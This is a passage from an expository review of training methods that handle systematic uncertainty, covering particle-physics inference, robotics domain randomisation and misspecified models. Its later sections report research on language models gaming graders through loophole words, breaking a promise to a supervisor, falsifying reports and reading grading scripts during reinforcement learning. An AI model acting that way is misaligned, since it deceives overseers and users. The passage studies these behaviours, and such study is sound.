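Independence from ν is only a means to an end. What the physicist wants is a narrow interval for the signal strength μ, and neither the classification loss nor the decorrelation penalty measures that. de Castro and Dorigo (2018), in *INFERNO*, drop both and train on the expected variance of the estimate of μ:

1. The network spreads each simulated event over a set of bins, for instance 0.9 of the event in one bin and 0.1 in another. This makes the counts change smoothly with the network's weights. The final analysis puts each event in its top bin.
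2. The program adds up the expected count in each bin and works out how the counts change with μ and ν.
3. It treats the expected counts as if they were the observed data (physicists call this an *Asimov dataset*) and calculates the second derivatives of −ln L with respect to μ and ν. These form the *Fisher information matrix*. A large entry on its diagonal means that the likelihood has a sharp peak in that parameter.
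4. It inverts the matrix. The entry for μ approximates the variance of the estimate of μ when the fit has to determine ν as well.
5. An update to the network's weights lowers that entry.

With one nuisance parameter, the loss is

variance of μ ≈ 1 / (I_μμ − I_μν² / I_νν)

where the I's are the entries of the matrix. I_μμ is the information about μ if ν were known, and the subtracted term is what ignorance of ν costs. That cost is small if ν changes the bin counts in a different pattern from μ, which makes I_μν small. It is also small if the data and the control measurement together determine ν well, which makes I_νν large. So the network doesn't need to make its output independent of ν, and can even improve the measurement by making ν easier to fit.

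A single bin is enough to show how this differs from classification. Let N be the expected count, s the signal in it, and Δ the change in the count when ν moves by one standard deviation of its control measurement. The formula then reduces to (N + Δ²)/s². Compare two selections:

- Selection A keeps 40 signal events and 400 background events, and Δ is 40.
- Selection B keeps 30 signal events and 400 background events, and Δ is 8.

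If ν were known, the uncertainty on μ would be 0.52 with A and 0.69 with B. When ν is unknown, it is 1.13 with A and 0.74 with B. A classifier trained on labels alone would favour A, because A keeps more signal for the same background.

de Castro and Dorigo tested the method on an artificial problem with three measurements per event, 50 expected signal events and 1,000 expected background events. The nuisance parameters were a shift of the background along one axis, its rate of decay along another and, in the hardest version, its total size. Because they had written the formulas themselves, they could also calculate what a perfect classifier and the full likelihood would give. The table shows the expected uncertainty on the number of signal events.

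| Method | No nuisance parameters | Two, with no control measurement | Three, with control measurements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained classifier | 15.0 | 23.9 | 26.7 |
| Perfect classifier | 15.0 | 24.9 | 28.0 |
| INFERNO | 15.5 | 17.0 | 18.7 |
| Full likelihood | 14.7 | 15.7 | 16.9 |

The perfect classifier does no better than the trained one, so the problem is the objective, and more data or a larger network would not have helped. INFERNO does much better than the classifiers when there is an error to be robust to, though slightly worse when there is none.

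The gain depends on which nuisance parameters are in the loss. When the training accounted for the shift but not the decay rate, and the final fit had to allow for both, the uncertainty was 21.4 instead of 17.0. The method also requires a differentiable description of how each parameter changes the simulated events. This is easy to provide for a shift or a rescaling, but harder for a change deep inside a simulator.

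### Results on Higgs data

*Optimal statistical inference in the presence of systematic uncertainties* (Wunsch, Jörger and colleagues, 2020) uses the same loss but keeps ordinary bins. Moving an event within a bin doesn't change the count, so the true gradient is zero almost everywhere. The method replaces it with the gradient of a smooth bump when updating the weights, but the loss still uses the same counts as the final analysis.

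The first test used two overlapping clusters, where the centre of the background could shift along one axis. The 68% interval for μ had a total width of 0.89 with an ordinary classifier and 0.75 with the new loss, and the best possible width was 0.72. The correlation between μ and the nuisance parameter in the fit fell from 64% to 13%, although the new loss has no term penalising correlation. It also has no λ to tune.

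Their second test used simulated Higgs decays to tau particles, with about 244 signal events and 35,000 background events. The nuisance was a 10% uncertainty in the missing momentum. The network received three measurements that shift with the missing momentum, but not the missing momentum itself.

| Loss | Uncertainty on μ |
|---|---|
| Ordinary classification | +0.69, −0.68 |
| Variance of μ, without the nuisance parameter | +0.65, −0.64 |
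| Variance of μ, with the nuisance parameter | +0.61, −0.60 |

The correlation with the nuisance parameter fell from 69% to 4%. But the middle row shows that only half of the improvement came from including the nuisance parameter, and the other half from training on the quantity that the analysis measures. Comparing only the top and bottom rows would make all of the improvement look like the result of robustness.

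A real analysis has far more nuisance parameters. In *Development of systematic uncertainty-aware neural network trainings for binned-likelihood analyses* (2025), the CMS Collaboration, which runs the other large general-purpose detector at the Large Hadron Collider, applied a modified version of this method to one of its own published Higgs measurements. The team kept one decay channel, one year of data-taking conditions and 86 of the 224 nuisance parameters for that subset. It dropped the rest, including those that describe the limited number of simulated events in each bin.

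Training on the variance from the start tends to push all the events into a few bins, so the team trained the network as an ordinary classifier for 300 steps before switching to the new loss. They also replaced the smooth bump with a simpler function that acts only inside each bin, so that events can cross the boundaries more easily.

With signal and background as the only two classes, the uncertainty on μ fell by 25%, from about 0.61 to 0.46. The statistical part rose slightly, from 0.29 to about 0.305, while the systematic part, calculated by subtracting the statistical part in quadrature, fell from about 0.54 to 0.34. The retrained network was therefore slightly worse at separating signal from background but much less sensitive to the modelled errors. The largest single contribution, from a correction to simulated Z boson decays, fell by nearly 60%. Those decays resemble the signal in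 the mass of the visible particles, and the retrained network relied much less on that measurement.

The gains were smaller in the full version of the task, which had five kinds of background and two ways of producing a Higgs boson. The uncertainty fell by 12% for Higgs bosons produced by gluon fusion and by 16% for those produced by the fusion of W or Z bosons. The 12% drop was in systematic uncertainty, because the statistical part hardly changed. Most of the 16% drop was statistical, so it probably reflects the better match between the loss and the measurement.

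All these figures come from Asimov datasets generated by the same model that supplied the nuisance parameters. They show how much narrower the interval would be if the 86 parameters described the errors correctly.

### Cancelling the first-order error

The expression I_μμ − I_μν²/I_νν also belongs to an older idea in statistics, *Neyman orthogonality*. Many estimates of μ come from solving an equation of the form

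average of ψ(x; μ, ν) = 0

with the analyst's best guess inserted for ν. The equation is Neyman-orthogonal if, at the true values μ₀ and ν₀,

∂/∂ν E[ψ(x; μ₀, ν)] = 0

where E is the average over possible data. A small error δ in the guess then has no first-order effect. It shifts the estimate of μ by an amount proportional to δ², so halving the error in ν cuts the damage to a quarter.

There is a standard way to build such an equation from a likelihood. Let S_μ and S_ν be the derivatives of ln L with respect to μ and ν, and take

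ψ = S_μ − (I_μν / I_νν) · S_ν

Moving ν by a small amount δ from its true value changes the average of S_μ by −I_μν·δ and the average of S_ν by −I_νν·δ. Multiplying the second change by I_μν/I_νν makes it equal to the first, so the subtraction cancels them. The information left in ψ is I_μμ − I_μν²/I_νν, and INFERNO minimises the inverse of this quantity. INFERNO can therefore be seen as a search for the bins that keep the most information about μ after the first-order effect of ν is removed.

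Rewards allow a simpler example. Suppose a reward model gives every output a score R, people check a random fraction of the outputs to find the true reward T, and an evaluator wants the average of T. An orthogonal estimate is the average of

R + (a/ê) · (T − R)

where a is 1 for a checked output and 0 otherwise, and ê is the fraction that the evaluator believes people checked. Suppose the true average is 0.6, the reward model scores everything 0.2 too high, and people checked 10% of outputs although the records say 11%.

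- Averaging R alone gives 0.8, which is 0.2 too high.
- Averaging (a/ê)·T, which uses only the checked outputs, gives 0.545, which is 0.055 too low.
- The orthogonal estimate gives 0.618, which is 0.018 too high.

The error in the third estimate is 0.2 × (1 − 0.10/0.11), a product of the two mistakes, so it disappears if either of them does. This protects an evaluation, but a policy trained on R alone would still exploit the errors in R. The protection covers only the quantities that appear in the equation, and it can fail when the guess for ν is far off, because the second-order term may then be large.

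### Measuring the sensitivity instead

An analyst may want to know how much the answer depends on an assumption before trying to reduce that dependence. Repeating the analysis under each alternative assumption would show this, but it takes too long if each repetition requires training a new network.

Elsemüller, Olischläger and colleagues (2023), in *Sensitivity-Aware Amortized Bayesian Inference*, train one network for all the alternatives. In *amortised* inference, a network learns from simulations to turn any dataset x into a probability distribution q over the unknown parameters θ. Training is slow, but each later analysis is nearly instant. Their version adds the assumptions as an extra input C, which can specify the prior or the choice of simulator, and minimises

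average over C of the average of −log q(θ | x, C)

where each θ and x come from a simulation run under the assumptions C. This extends the idea of a parameterised classifier from a physical parameter to the analyst's own choices. After training, the analyst changes C and reads off the new answer.

In a model of an early disease outbreak, with 16,384 simulations, training one network and testing 1,000 priors took 26 minutes. The researchers estimate that training a separate network for each prior would have taken 5,557 minutes. The average error rose slightly, from 5.42 to 5.53. In a second application, the forecast date for 1.5 °C of global warming depended on which climate model they assumed, but hardly on the emission scenario or the prior.

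In their third application, Elsemüller and colleagues compared four models of human decision-making. They combined 81 priors, 100 resampled datasets and 20 identically designed networks, which gave 162,000 results. Changing the prior or resampling the data made comparatively little difference. But results on the real data differed greatly from network to network, even though the networks had performed almost perfectly on simulated data. The researchers take this as a sign that the simulators didn't match reality.

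This method leaves the dependence on the assumptions in place, where the analyst can see it. Decorrelation tries to remove that dependence, which is dangerous when the variations used in training only roughly represent the real error.

### A cautionary tale

The CMS team recognized that its own method could understate the uncertainty. A nuisance parameter may happen to cover a simulation flaw that it wasn't meant to describe. If training steers the network towards events on which that parameter has little effect, the stated uncertainty shrinks and may no longer cover the flaw, which is still present.

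Ghosh and Nachman measured this effect for decorrelation in two experiments where they held back a stand-in for the truth. Both experiments concern *theory uncertainties*, which come from approximations in the calculations behind a simulator rather than from a measurement with a known error.

The first experiment used three simulators, Pythia, Herwig and Sherpa. Nobody can calculate from first principles how quarks and gluons turn into the particles in a jet, so simulators rely on approximate models. Pythia uses one kind of model and Herwig another, and physicists commonly treat the difference between their predictions as the uncertainty. Sherpa uses the same general kind of model as Herwig but implements it differently.

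The task was again to separate W boson jets from ordinary jets, this time with seven measurements per jet. The researchers trained one classifier on Pythia jets in the usual way. They trained another on Pythia and Herwig jets, with an adversary that predicted from the classifier's score which program had produced each jet. They set each classifier's threshold to keep 10% of the W jets and compared how well the classifiers rejected ordinary jets from each program.

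The rejection differed between Pythia and Herwig by about 40% with the usual classifier and about 20% with the adversarial one. The adversarial classifier also performed worse overall, which is normal when training for robustness. However, the difference between Pythia and Sherpa was nearly the same for both classifiers. Physicists often have only Pythia and Herwig, and in that case adversarial training would have halved the stated uncertainty without making the classifier any more reliable on jets from a third source.

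If the original uncertainty was well calibrated and the errors are Gaussian, halving it in this way cuts the coverage of a 68% interval to 38%.

To see why, we can treat each simulator as a point in a space of possible descriptions of jets, and let u be the step from Pythia to Herwig. A small step d changes the classifier's rejection rate by about w · d, where the vector w depends on the classifier. The step from Pythia to nature is a·u + b·v, where v is some direction in which Pythia and Herwig don't differ. The adversary pushes w · u towards zero but puts no limit on w · v, and the physicist can measure only w · u.

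This could be because only two simulators were compared, so the second experiment used an error with a continuous parameter. Theorists calculate collision rates as a series of ever smaller terms and stop after the first few. The truncated result depends on the *factorisation scale*, which would not affect the complete series. Physicists vary this and other arbitrary scales by a factor of two to estimate a theory uncertainty.

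Ghosh and Nachman deliberately simulated the production of single top quarks at *leading order*, which keeps only the first term of the series, and used the more accurate *next-to-leading-order* calculation as the truth. The background was the production of W bosons with jets. At a threshold that kept 10% of the top-quark events, the usual classifier let through about one background event in 75. Its rejection was about 15% lower on next-to-leading-order events.

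They then trained a classifier against an adversary that predicted the scale, which ranged from half to twice its standard value. The classifier's response to the scale fell by a factor of two or more, and so did the stated uncertainty. Background rejection fell by about half. The gap between the leading-order and next-to-leading-order results stayed about the same or grew.

These are only two examples with one kind of adversary, and Sherpa and the next-to-leading-order calculation only approximate nature, but the argument doesn't depend on those details. Adding Sherpa to the training would shrink the difference to Sherpa and leave no independent simulator to check against. Ghosh and Nachman conclude that physicists should not decorrelate theory uncertainties until they know the complete set of parameters behind them. An analyst who decorrelates anyway should at least keep one independent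 variation out of the training, as Ghosh and Nachman did.

They extend the warning to other training methods that account for uncertainty, and it applies to part of the CMS result, whose 86 nuisance parameters include conventional scale variations for the Higgs signal. Some of the 25% improvement could therefore come from a smaller estimate of the theory error rather than a reduction in the error itself. The Asimov datasets can't reveal this because their scale variations are correct by construction.

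### Turning theory errors into real parameters

The condition that Ghosh and Nachman set, a complete list of parameters, may be achievable for some theory errors. Tackmann (2024), in *Beyond Scale Variations*, argues that the trouble lies in the scale variations and proposes to replace them. Write the prediction as a series in a small quantity α:

f = f₀ + f₁α + f₂α² + f₃α³ + …

A next-to-leading-order calculation includes f₀ and f₁α but omits f₂α² and all higher-order terms. The f₂α² term normally accounts for most of the resulting error. Changing the scale amounts to replacing α with α(1 + b₀α + …), where b₀ is about 0.85 when the scale changes by a factor of two. The prediction then changes by roughly b₀f₁α², which has the same power of α as the largest missing term but depends on f₁ instead of f₂.

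Suppose α = 0.1, f₁ = 0.5 and f₂ = 4. The scale variation gives an uncertainty of about 0.004, but the missing term is 0.04. f₁ need not be a good guide to f₂, which can involve types of collision that don't occur at lower orders. The mismatch is worse for a whole spectrum, because f₁ and f₂ vary differently from bin to bin and no single value of the scale can reproduce the missing term in every bin. The scale has no true value to find, so Tackmann says that physicists cannot legitimately profile it, although they commonly do.

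This explains the result of the top-quark experiment. The adversary removed the classifier's response to an artificial change in the terms already calculated, but the training did not include the missing terms.

Tackmann's alternative is to put the missing term into the prediction, with unknown numbers in it:

f = f₀ + f₁α + f₂(θ)α²

The θ's are *theory nuisance parameters*. Each has a true value that theorists could in principle calculate. Until they do, they can estimate a plausible range from the typical size of the corresponding terms in series they have already calculated. An analyst can treat θ like the tau energy scale, varying it, profiling it and using the data to narrow its range.

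Real parameters also give the right correlations between predictions. If two predictions have the same relative uncertainty δ and correlation ρ, the relative uncertainty of their ratio is δ·√(2(1 − ρ)). This is 0.1δ at ρ = 99.5% and 0.2δ at ρ = 98%, so a difference of 1.5 percentage points in the correlation doubles the uncertainty. Scale variations don't determine ρ, so physicists have to assume a value. With theory nuisance parameters, ρ follows from which predictions contain the same θ. The CMS Collaboration has used a theory model of this kind in a precise measurement of the W boson's mass.

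Cridge, Marinelli and Tackmann (2025), in *Theory Uncertainties in the Extraction of α_s from Drell-Yan*, tested the approach on a hard case, measuring the strength of the strong nuclear force from the sideways momentum of Z bosons. A change in that strength shifts the peak of the momentum spectrum slightly, and missing terms in the series can produce almost the same shift. The study used artificial data with the bins and experimental uncertainties of a real ATLAS measurement. It found that the uncertainty from scale variations was unreliable and depended on arbitrary assumptions about correlations, while theory nuisance parameters worked as intended and the fit could constrain them. Cridge and colleagues use this to question a published result from ATLAS data with a claimed precision of 0.8%, as good as the world average.

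Artificial data is a favourable test because the series in the fit has the same structure as the one that produced the data. The study also found that effects outside the series, which the analyst has to model separately, cause large uncertainties.

Theory nuisance parameters could therefore give the top-quark experiment a valid basis, because an adversary or a variance loss would then act on the terms that are really missing. They don't help with the comparison of Pythia, Herwig and Sherpa. Tackmann's method needs a series whose missing terms theorists can define, even if they can't yet calculate them. The simulators' models of how jets form don't come from such a series, so no list of parameters accounts for the difference between two programs. The same is true of the difference between two language models used as judges.

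## Does training across many versions of a simulator carry over to reality?

Robotics simulators, like the physicists' jet simulators, have some errors that no one can correct by fitting a parameter. Researchers can keep changing the simulator during training so that a policy can't rely on the details of any one version.

### Jakobi's unreliable simulators

An early and unusually clear version of this idea comes from Jakobi (1997), in *Evolutionary Robotics and the Radical Envelope of Noise Hypothesis*. Jakobi evolved small neural networks to control robots, using a genetic algorithm that scored each network over several simulated trials. He separated the parts of a simulator that model something real, however roughly, from the parts that exist only because the program needs some value there. He called them "base set aspects" and "implementation aspects", and proposed a rule for each:

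- Vary every implementation aspect so much from trial to trial that a controller gains nothing by using it.
- Vary every base set aspect a little, by about as much as the simulator might be wrong, so that only controllers that tolerate the error score well on every trial.

The variation has to happen between trials. In earlier experiments, Jakobi and colleagues added more noise than the real robot has, at the same level in every trial. This produced controllers that used the noise and failed badly on the real robot.

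In Jakobi's first test, a wheeled robot less than 6 cm across had to drive down a corridor, detect which side a light came from, and turn to that side at a T-junction. When the simulated robot reached the end of the corridor, the program moved it into the middle of a second corridor, facing the wall, so the junction itself was never simulated. This left a solid wall behind the robot where the real maze has an opening, so the program made the sensor readings from that stretch of wall sometimes high, sometimes low and sometimes random. Corridor width varied between 13 and 23 cm, and a random offset to the wheel speeds made the robot veer.

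The simulator was about 300 lines of code. Evolving the controller took around four hours, compared with an estimated 17 months on a real robot. It made the correct turn in all 60 real-world trials, including 20 in a corridor 11 cm wide, narrower than any in the simulation.

In a second, harder test, a robot with a camera had to approach a white triangle and avoid a white square while lamps flashed overhead. Jakobi modelled only two brightness ranges, 0 to 13 for pixels showing the black wall and 14 or 15 for pixels showing a shape. The way values moved within those ranges changed from trial to trial, and pixels showing the floor or ceiling could take any value. The robot succeeded in 195 of 200 real trials. Controllers that other researchers had evolved on the real robot were about 80% reliable in steady light and failed completely under the flashing lamps.

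That comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the variation, because Jakobi also used a different network and a different genetic algorithm. He had first tried the original network and algorithm, but no reliable controller evolved with so much variation. The method's main practical limit is that enough variation to hide every flaw may make the task impossible for the learner. The designer also has to notice every implementation aspect, and Jakobi warns that some are subtle by-products of how the program works.

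### Domain randomisation

The modern name for this approach is *domain randomisation*. Let ξ stand for the simulator's adjustable parameters, such as friction, mass and lighting. The algorithm is short:

1. Choose a probability distribution for ξ.
2. At the start of each episode, draw a value of ξ and set up the simulator with it.
3. Run the policy without telling it ξ, and record the rewards.
4. Update the policy to raise its average reward over all the episodes.

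In *Domain Randomization for Transferring Deep Neural Networks*, Tobin, Fong and colleagues (2017) trained a network to locate objects in simulated images with random, deliberately unrealistic textures. They hoped that, with enough variety in training, the network would treat real images as one more variation. On real camera images, it was accurate to 1.5 cm, even with distracting or partly hidden objects, and a robot used it to pick objects out of clutter.

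A policy can score well on average but badly in some versions of the simulator. The strictest alternative is to maximise the reward in the worst version, but the policy then depends entirely on the most extreme value the designer allows. EPOpt (Rajeswaran et al., 2016) is a compromise. It runs a batch of episodes with different values of ξ and updates the policy only on the worst-scoring fraction. Keeping all the episodes gives ordinary domain randomisation, and keeping a very small fraction approaches the worst-case objective.

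### An example with an unknown gain

Suppose a motor multiplies every command a by an unknown gain k, which is 0.5 or 1.5 with equal probability. The target output is 1, and the loss is the squared error, (1 − ka)².

| Policy | Loss if k = 0.5 | Loss if k = 1.5 | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best fixed action on average, a = 0.8 | 0.36 | 0.04 | 0.20 |
| Best fixed action in the worst case, a = 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
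| Action matched to k (2 or 0.67) | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The action with the lowest average loss is the mean of k divided by the mean of k², which is 1/1.25 = 0.8. Minimizing the worst-case loss instead gives an action of 1, which reduces the largest loss from 0.36 to 0.25 but raises the average from 0.20 to 0.25. EPOpt gives an action between these two, about 0.91, if it trains on the worst three quarters of episodes, and an action of 1 if it trains on the worst half or less.

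A fixed action performs worse as the range of k widens. If k could be 0.1 or 1.9, the best fixed action on average would be 0.55, with a loss of 0.45. If k could be −1 or 1, the best fixed action would be 0, which means doing nothing. A designer who widens the ranges to be safe may therefore get a policy whose actions are too small. Measuring the real system first, as the team with the peg-inserting arm did, helps keep the ranges narrow.

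A policy with memory can avoid most of this loss. After sending a = 0.8 once, it can work out k from the result, which is either 0.4 or 1.2, and choose the right action from the second attempt onwards. Over ten attempts, its total loss averages 0.2, compared with 2.0 for the best fixed action. A recurrent network can learn this behaviour by training on the average reward. Each episode has a single k, so the network can combine evidence from all its steps, which amounts to marginalising over k for the whole episode.

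Memory helps only if the policy can see the results of its actions and those actions are informative. When k is −1 or 1, the policy learns nothing about the sign of k from an action of 0. It can learn the sign from a small test command that adds almost nothing to the loss, so the total loss over ten attempts falls from 10 to about 1.

Training on too few versions is also risky, because the network might learn only to sort motors into "weak" and "strong". If the real k were 0.9, the first result would be 0.72, which is closer to 0.4 than to 1.2. The policy would treat the motor as weak and send a = 2, for a loss of 0.64. The fixed action of 0.8 would give a loss of only 0.08. Training on every value between 0.5 and 1.5 would teach the network to estimate k.

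### When does the theory guarantee transfer?

In *Understanding Domain Randomization for Sim-to-real Transfer*, Chen, Hu and Jin (2021) treat the simulator as a set of possible environments and compare a policy trained with domain randomisation to the best policy for the real environment. They prove that the difference in performance can be small even without real training data, and emphasise that the policy should use memory.

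The central step of the proof is easy to follow when there are M equally likely versions. Suppose a learning procedure starts without knowing which version it is in, and over the whole task loses at most L compared with a policy that knew from the start.

1. Domain randomisation finds the policy with the best average, so its average loss is also at most L.
2. No policy can beat the best policy for a version in that version, so none of the M losses is negative.
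3. The loss in any single version, including the real one, is therefore at most M × L.

In the motor example with memory, M is 2 and L can be 0.2 on average, so the loss for either motor is at most 0.4. The actual losses are 0.36 and 0.04.

The question about simulators then becomes how quickly a policy can learn during the task. With a finite set of simulator versions, the total loss of a policy with memory grows roughly with the square root of the task's length, so its average loss per step shrinks towards zero. Without memory, the motor policy keeps losing 0.2 per step on average for as long as the task lasts.

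The guarantee holds only if the real environment is one of the versions in the set. If the parameters vary continuously, similar values must also produce similar behaviour. The policy must be able to get from any situation to any other within a limited time, because otherwise a mistake made while identifying the system could be permanent, as when a robot testing a table's friction pushes a glass off and breaks it. Finally, the proof assumes that training finds the policy with the best average performance across the versions, which no algorithm guarantees for a large neural network.

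The factor M is a warning too. Adding versions makes it more likely that the set includes reality, but it also weakens the bound.

### Fitting the simulator where a policy would exploit it

Randomisation leaves the simulator's errors in place. With some access to the real system, a designer can instead correct the errors that matter most. A simulator learned from data usually minimises its average prediction error, and a policy may then find the few situations where the predictions are badly wrong. Dann, Mansour and Mohri (2026), in *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning*, propose choosing the simulator M̂ that solves

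min over M̂ of max over π of |V_π(M) − V_π(M̂)|

where V_π(M) is the total reward that policy π earns in the real environment M. The best simulator is the one whose worst misjudgement of any policy is smallest.

Searching over all policies would take too long, so the practical algorithm looks for large local errors:

1. Fit the simulator to the data collected so far.
2. Train a second network, the *critic*, to tell the simulator's predictions from what really happened next. The difference between its scores for the two estimates the local error.
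3. Train a policy in the real environment with this error as its reward, so that it seeks out places where the simulator is wrong.
4. Add the new data, refit the simulator and repeat.

Dann and colleagues prove that the simulator's error in evaluating any policy is at most a constant times the largest error a policy can accumulate in step 3.

The data also have to cover the situations that policies visit. Let κ be the largest ratio of how often a policy visits a situation to how often the data contain it. The average error the policy encounters may then be up to κ times the average error in the data. If the policy spends 20% of its time in a windy gap that supplied 0.1% of the data, κ is at least 200.

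In one experiment, the researchers started with data that under-represented difficult situations, such as contact with the ground. On a pendulum task, their method reduced the simulator's error in those situations from 0.178 with ordinary fitting to 0.081, but raised its average error from 0.055 to 0.076. On four other tasks, it reduced both errors. However, the method also used extra data from difficult situations, which the ordinary simulator never received, and that data alone could account for much of the improvement.

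Policies trained entirely inside simulators learned with the new method came close to the best possible reward on all four control tasks. Policies trained inside an ordinary learned simulator, whose data came from a reward-seeking policy, failed on three. The two methods differed in both fitting and data collection, so the comparison doesn't show how much each difference contributed.

The "real environment" was another physics simulator, MuJoCo, and each method used a million steps in it. On a physical robot that would be slow, and a policy that seeks out prediction errors might cause damage. The practical algorithm is also less focused than the original idea, because the critic penalises every wrong prediction, including those that don't affect the reward.

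Dann and colleagues suggest doing the same for reward models, by fitting them where a policy would exploit them. The clinical-notes experiment described earlier did this on a small scale, through the choice of which notes to label.

### What changes when the grader varies

A simulator can have the wrong definition of success as well as the wrong physics. *Physical AI* (2026) calls this an "objective gap" and gives the example of a simulator that counts a part as inserted once it reaches the right depth, even though it would not hold in a real fixture. Randomising friction doesn't help, because every version of the simulator counts the same bad insertion as a success. The obvious response is to vary the success test too, or, for a language model, to train with many different graders.

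Training against several flawed graders can work if the policy can't tell them apart. Suppose one grader wrongly accepts any answer containing "Certainly", another wrongly accepts any answer containing "python", and each marks half the questions. A correct answer always earns 1, while a wrong answer containing one of those words earns 0.5 on average. Training then favors correct answers on questions the model can usually solve. Egashira and colleagues found much the same when a single loophole was open half the time.

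This can easily fail in two ways. First, if the model can solve a question only 30% of the time, using one loophole still earns more reward on average than trying to solve it. Reversing that would take at least four graders, each with a different loophole. Second, a wrong answer that contains both graders' loophole words earns 1 every time. This breaks Jakobi's rule that the different instances of an unreliable feature must have nothing in common, because a single answer satisfies them all.

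The larger problem is that a policy with memory, or any other way of identifying its grader, can exploit each grader separately. Domain randomisation works on robots because the policy can infer which physics it faces. Inferring k improves its performance on the real task, since (1 − ka)² is the right loss for every motor. Changing the grader, however, changes what counts as success. A language model that recognises its grader from the format of the question can use "Certainly" with one and "python" with the other, and get full marks without solving the user's problem.

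### Do models act on what they believe about the grader?

In *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) try to measure *reward-seeking*, which they define as basing behaviour on beliefs about what the grader rewards. It is hard to detect in ordinary use because a reward-seeking model and a model with the goal of helping its users behave identically whenever the grader rewards helpful behaviour.

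Telling the model in a prompt what the grader prefers isn't a reliable test, since a capable model may suspect a trick. The researchers instead changed the model's beliefs by training it on thousands of invented documents, including articles, memos and style guides. The documents described what graders and others prefer but not how AI models behave, so that the model couldn't just imitate behavior it had read about.

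The documents always put the grader in conflict with someone else. If a model merely learned that graders like a certain coding style, it might adopt the style because it assumed that users like it too. So the researchers trained two copies of each model:

- In one copy's documents, the grader prefers style f and the users prefer the opposite.
- In the other copy's documents, the preferences are the other way round.

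The *grader gap* is how much more often the first copy uses style f. A positive gap means the model follows the grader. The full paper, *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, mostly reports the gap in log-odds, log(p/(1 − p)), because percentages near 0 or 100 have little room to move.

The researchers applied the test to four checkpoints from a reinforcement-learning run of OpenAI's o3 model that included no safety training. The styles were harmless choices, such as single or double quotation marks. Averaged over 14 sets of coding tasks, the grader gap grew from the early checkpoint to the late one, whether the grader was paired with users, OpenAI's leadership or an invented EU law. Gaps for pairs without the grader changed comparatively little. The increase was clear on some task sets, but it was smaller and the evidence was mixed on two of the four that the researchers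 examined most closely.

In another experiment, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, and then needed that tool to complete its work. The table shows how often it broke the promise.

| Checkpoint | Believes the grader rewards completion and leadership wants honesty | Believes the reverse |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

In log-odds, the gap grew from about 0.7 to 4.2. A second test, in which the model could falsify a report, showed the same pattern. At the early checkpoint, both sets of documents lowered the rate well below its starting point, probably because they contained so much about honesty. The gap between the rates is therefore more informative than the rates themselves.

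The researchers also checked the method on models they had trained to have particular loyalties. On short programming tasks, it correctly identified models trained to please the grader, users or OpenAI's leadership. On three other task sets, it wrongly indicated that the user-pleasing model slightly favoured the grader. Højmark and colleagues blame weak training of that model, not the test, partly because the original model already leaned towards the grader. Results from two models that Redwood Research had trained to cheat on tests supported the method better. On one coding style, the average gap rose from 33 to 86 percentage points for one model, and from 2 to 15 for the other, which had learned to cheat less thoroughly.

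Models also look for information about their graders even when they haven't been given false beliefs. Checkpoints from the o3 run searched for or opened the grading script in up to a third of attempts on the reward-seeking tests. In one hand-picked example, a user asked for a random odd number, but stray text in the prompt described a grader that rewarded even ones, and the model answered 4. Varying the graders gives little protection against a model that can find out which one is scoring it.

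### Does variety encourage reward-seeking?

The o3 results show that reward-seeking grew over one training run, but not that variety among graders or tasks caused the growth. The case for that cause is so far a theoretical argument, and measurements support some of its parts.

The argument starts from an equation that biologists use to describe natural selection, the *Price equation*. Let z measure some trait of an output, such as whether it contains a certain phrase, and let w be the factor by which an update multiplies that output's probability. Then

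change in the average of z = Cov(w, z) / (average of w) + transmission

where the transmission term covers changes in the trait scores of the outputs themselves. A trait spreads if it tends to occur in outputs that training makes more likely. For a yes-or-no trait and a correct checker, the covariance between trait and advantage is the trait's frequency multiplied by its conditional advantage, the same product that Egashira and colleagues used for loopholes.

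*Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) tested the equation on features inside a language model as it learned school mathematics. The researchers trained only the layers after the one where they measured the features, which removed the transmission term. Over 20 updates, features initially correlated with correct answers generally became more active, and negatively correlated ones became less active. These changes levelled off after three to five updates, while accuracy kept improving. The equation described the changes accurately, although the features were not part of the reward.

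Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues, introduces a related framework, *Trait Selection Decomposition*. It expresses the pressures that make a trait more or less common as measurable quantities, and the team tested it on several reinforcement-learning set-ups. The framework predicts that, with the same amount of computation, more varied training will favour strategies that work in every environment, including reward-seeking.

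A small calculation shows why. Suppose a narrow trick earns reward in only one environment, while working out what the grader rewards earns it in all of them. The trick starts with 10,000 times as much weight, and each update multiplies the weight of any strategy that earned a reward by 1.1.

- After 100 updates in a single environment, both have grown by the same factor, so the trick is still 10,000 times as common.
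- If the 100 updates cover 100 environments, each trick gets only one. Reward-seeking gets all 100, so its weight relative to any one trick grows about 12,500-fold, and it is now slightly more common.

*Physics of RL* reaches a similar conclusion with a more careful toy model, in which enough diversity makes reward-seeking dominant even when it starts out very rare. The same reasoning also applies to any other strategy that works everywhere, including solving the task as intended. Diversity removes narrow tricks, but it can't separate an honest solver from a reward-seeker if both get full marks from every grader.

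Højmark and colleagues raise the same concern about the usual remedy of adding training cases where the proxy and the target disagree. If the grader marks the new cases correctly, a reward-seeker that predicts the grader's marks still scores as well as a model with the intended goal. One could test the prediction directly by training copies of one model with equal computation, some on a few graders and some on many, and comparing their grader gaps.

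## What if the real error is not among those modelled?

Profiling, decorrelation and domain randomisation all start from a list of things that might be wrong with the proxy. The proxy is *misspecified* when no setting of the listed parameters, including nuisance parameters, reproduces reality. The fit then settles on a wrong value, and more data shrink the estimated uncertainty around that value.

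### A straight line through a curve

In *Inverting an Imperfect Model*, O'Hagan (2015) illustrates this with a machine that turns effort x into work. The simulator is a straight line, βx, where β is the machine's efficiency. The true β is 0.65, but the real machine loses some work to friction, so its output is 0.65x/(1 + 0.05x). At x = 4 it produces 2.17 units of work, while the simulator with the correct β predicts 2.6.

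Suppose an analyst fits the line by least squares to measurements z. Write each measurement as z = βx + δ(x) + e, where δ(x) is the difference between the real machine and the line, and e is random noise. The estimate is Σxz/Σx², which expands to

estimate = β + Σxδ(x)/Σx² + Σxe/Σx²

The last term is the effect of noise, which shrinks in proportion to 1/√n as the number of measurements n grows. The middle term is the effect of friction. Its numerator and denominator both grow in proportion to n, so the term approaches a nonzero constant. The usual uncertainty formula includes only the noise.

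O'Hagan's results, with the stated uncertainty after each estimate, show this happening:

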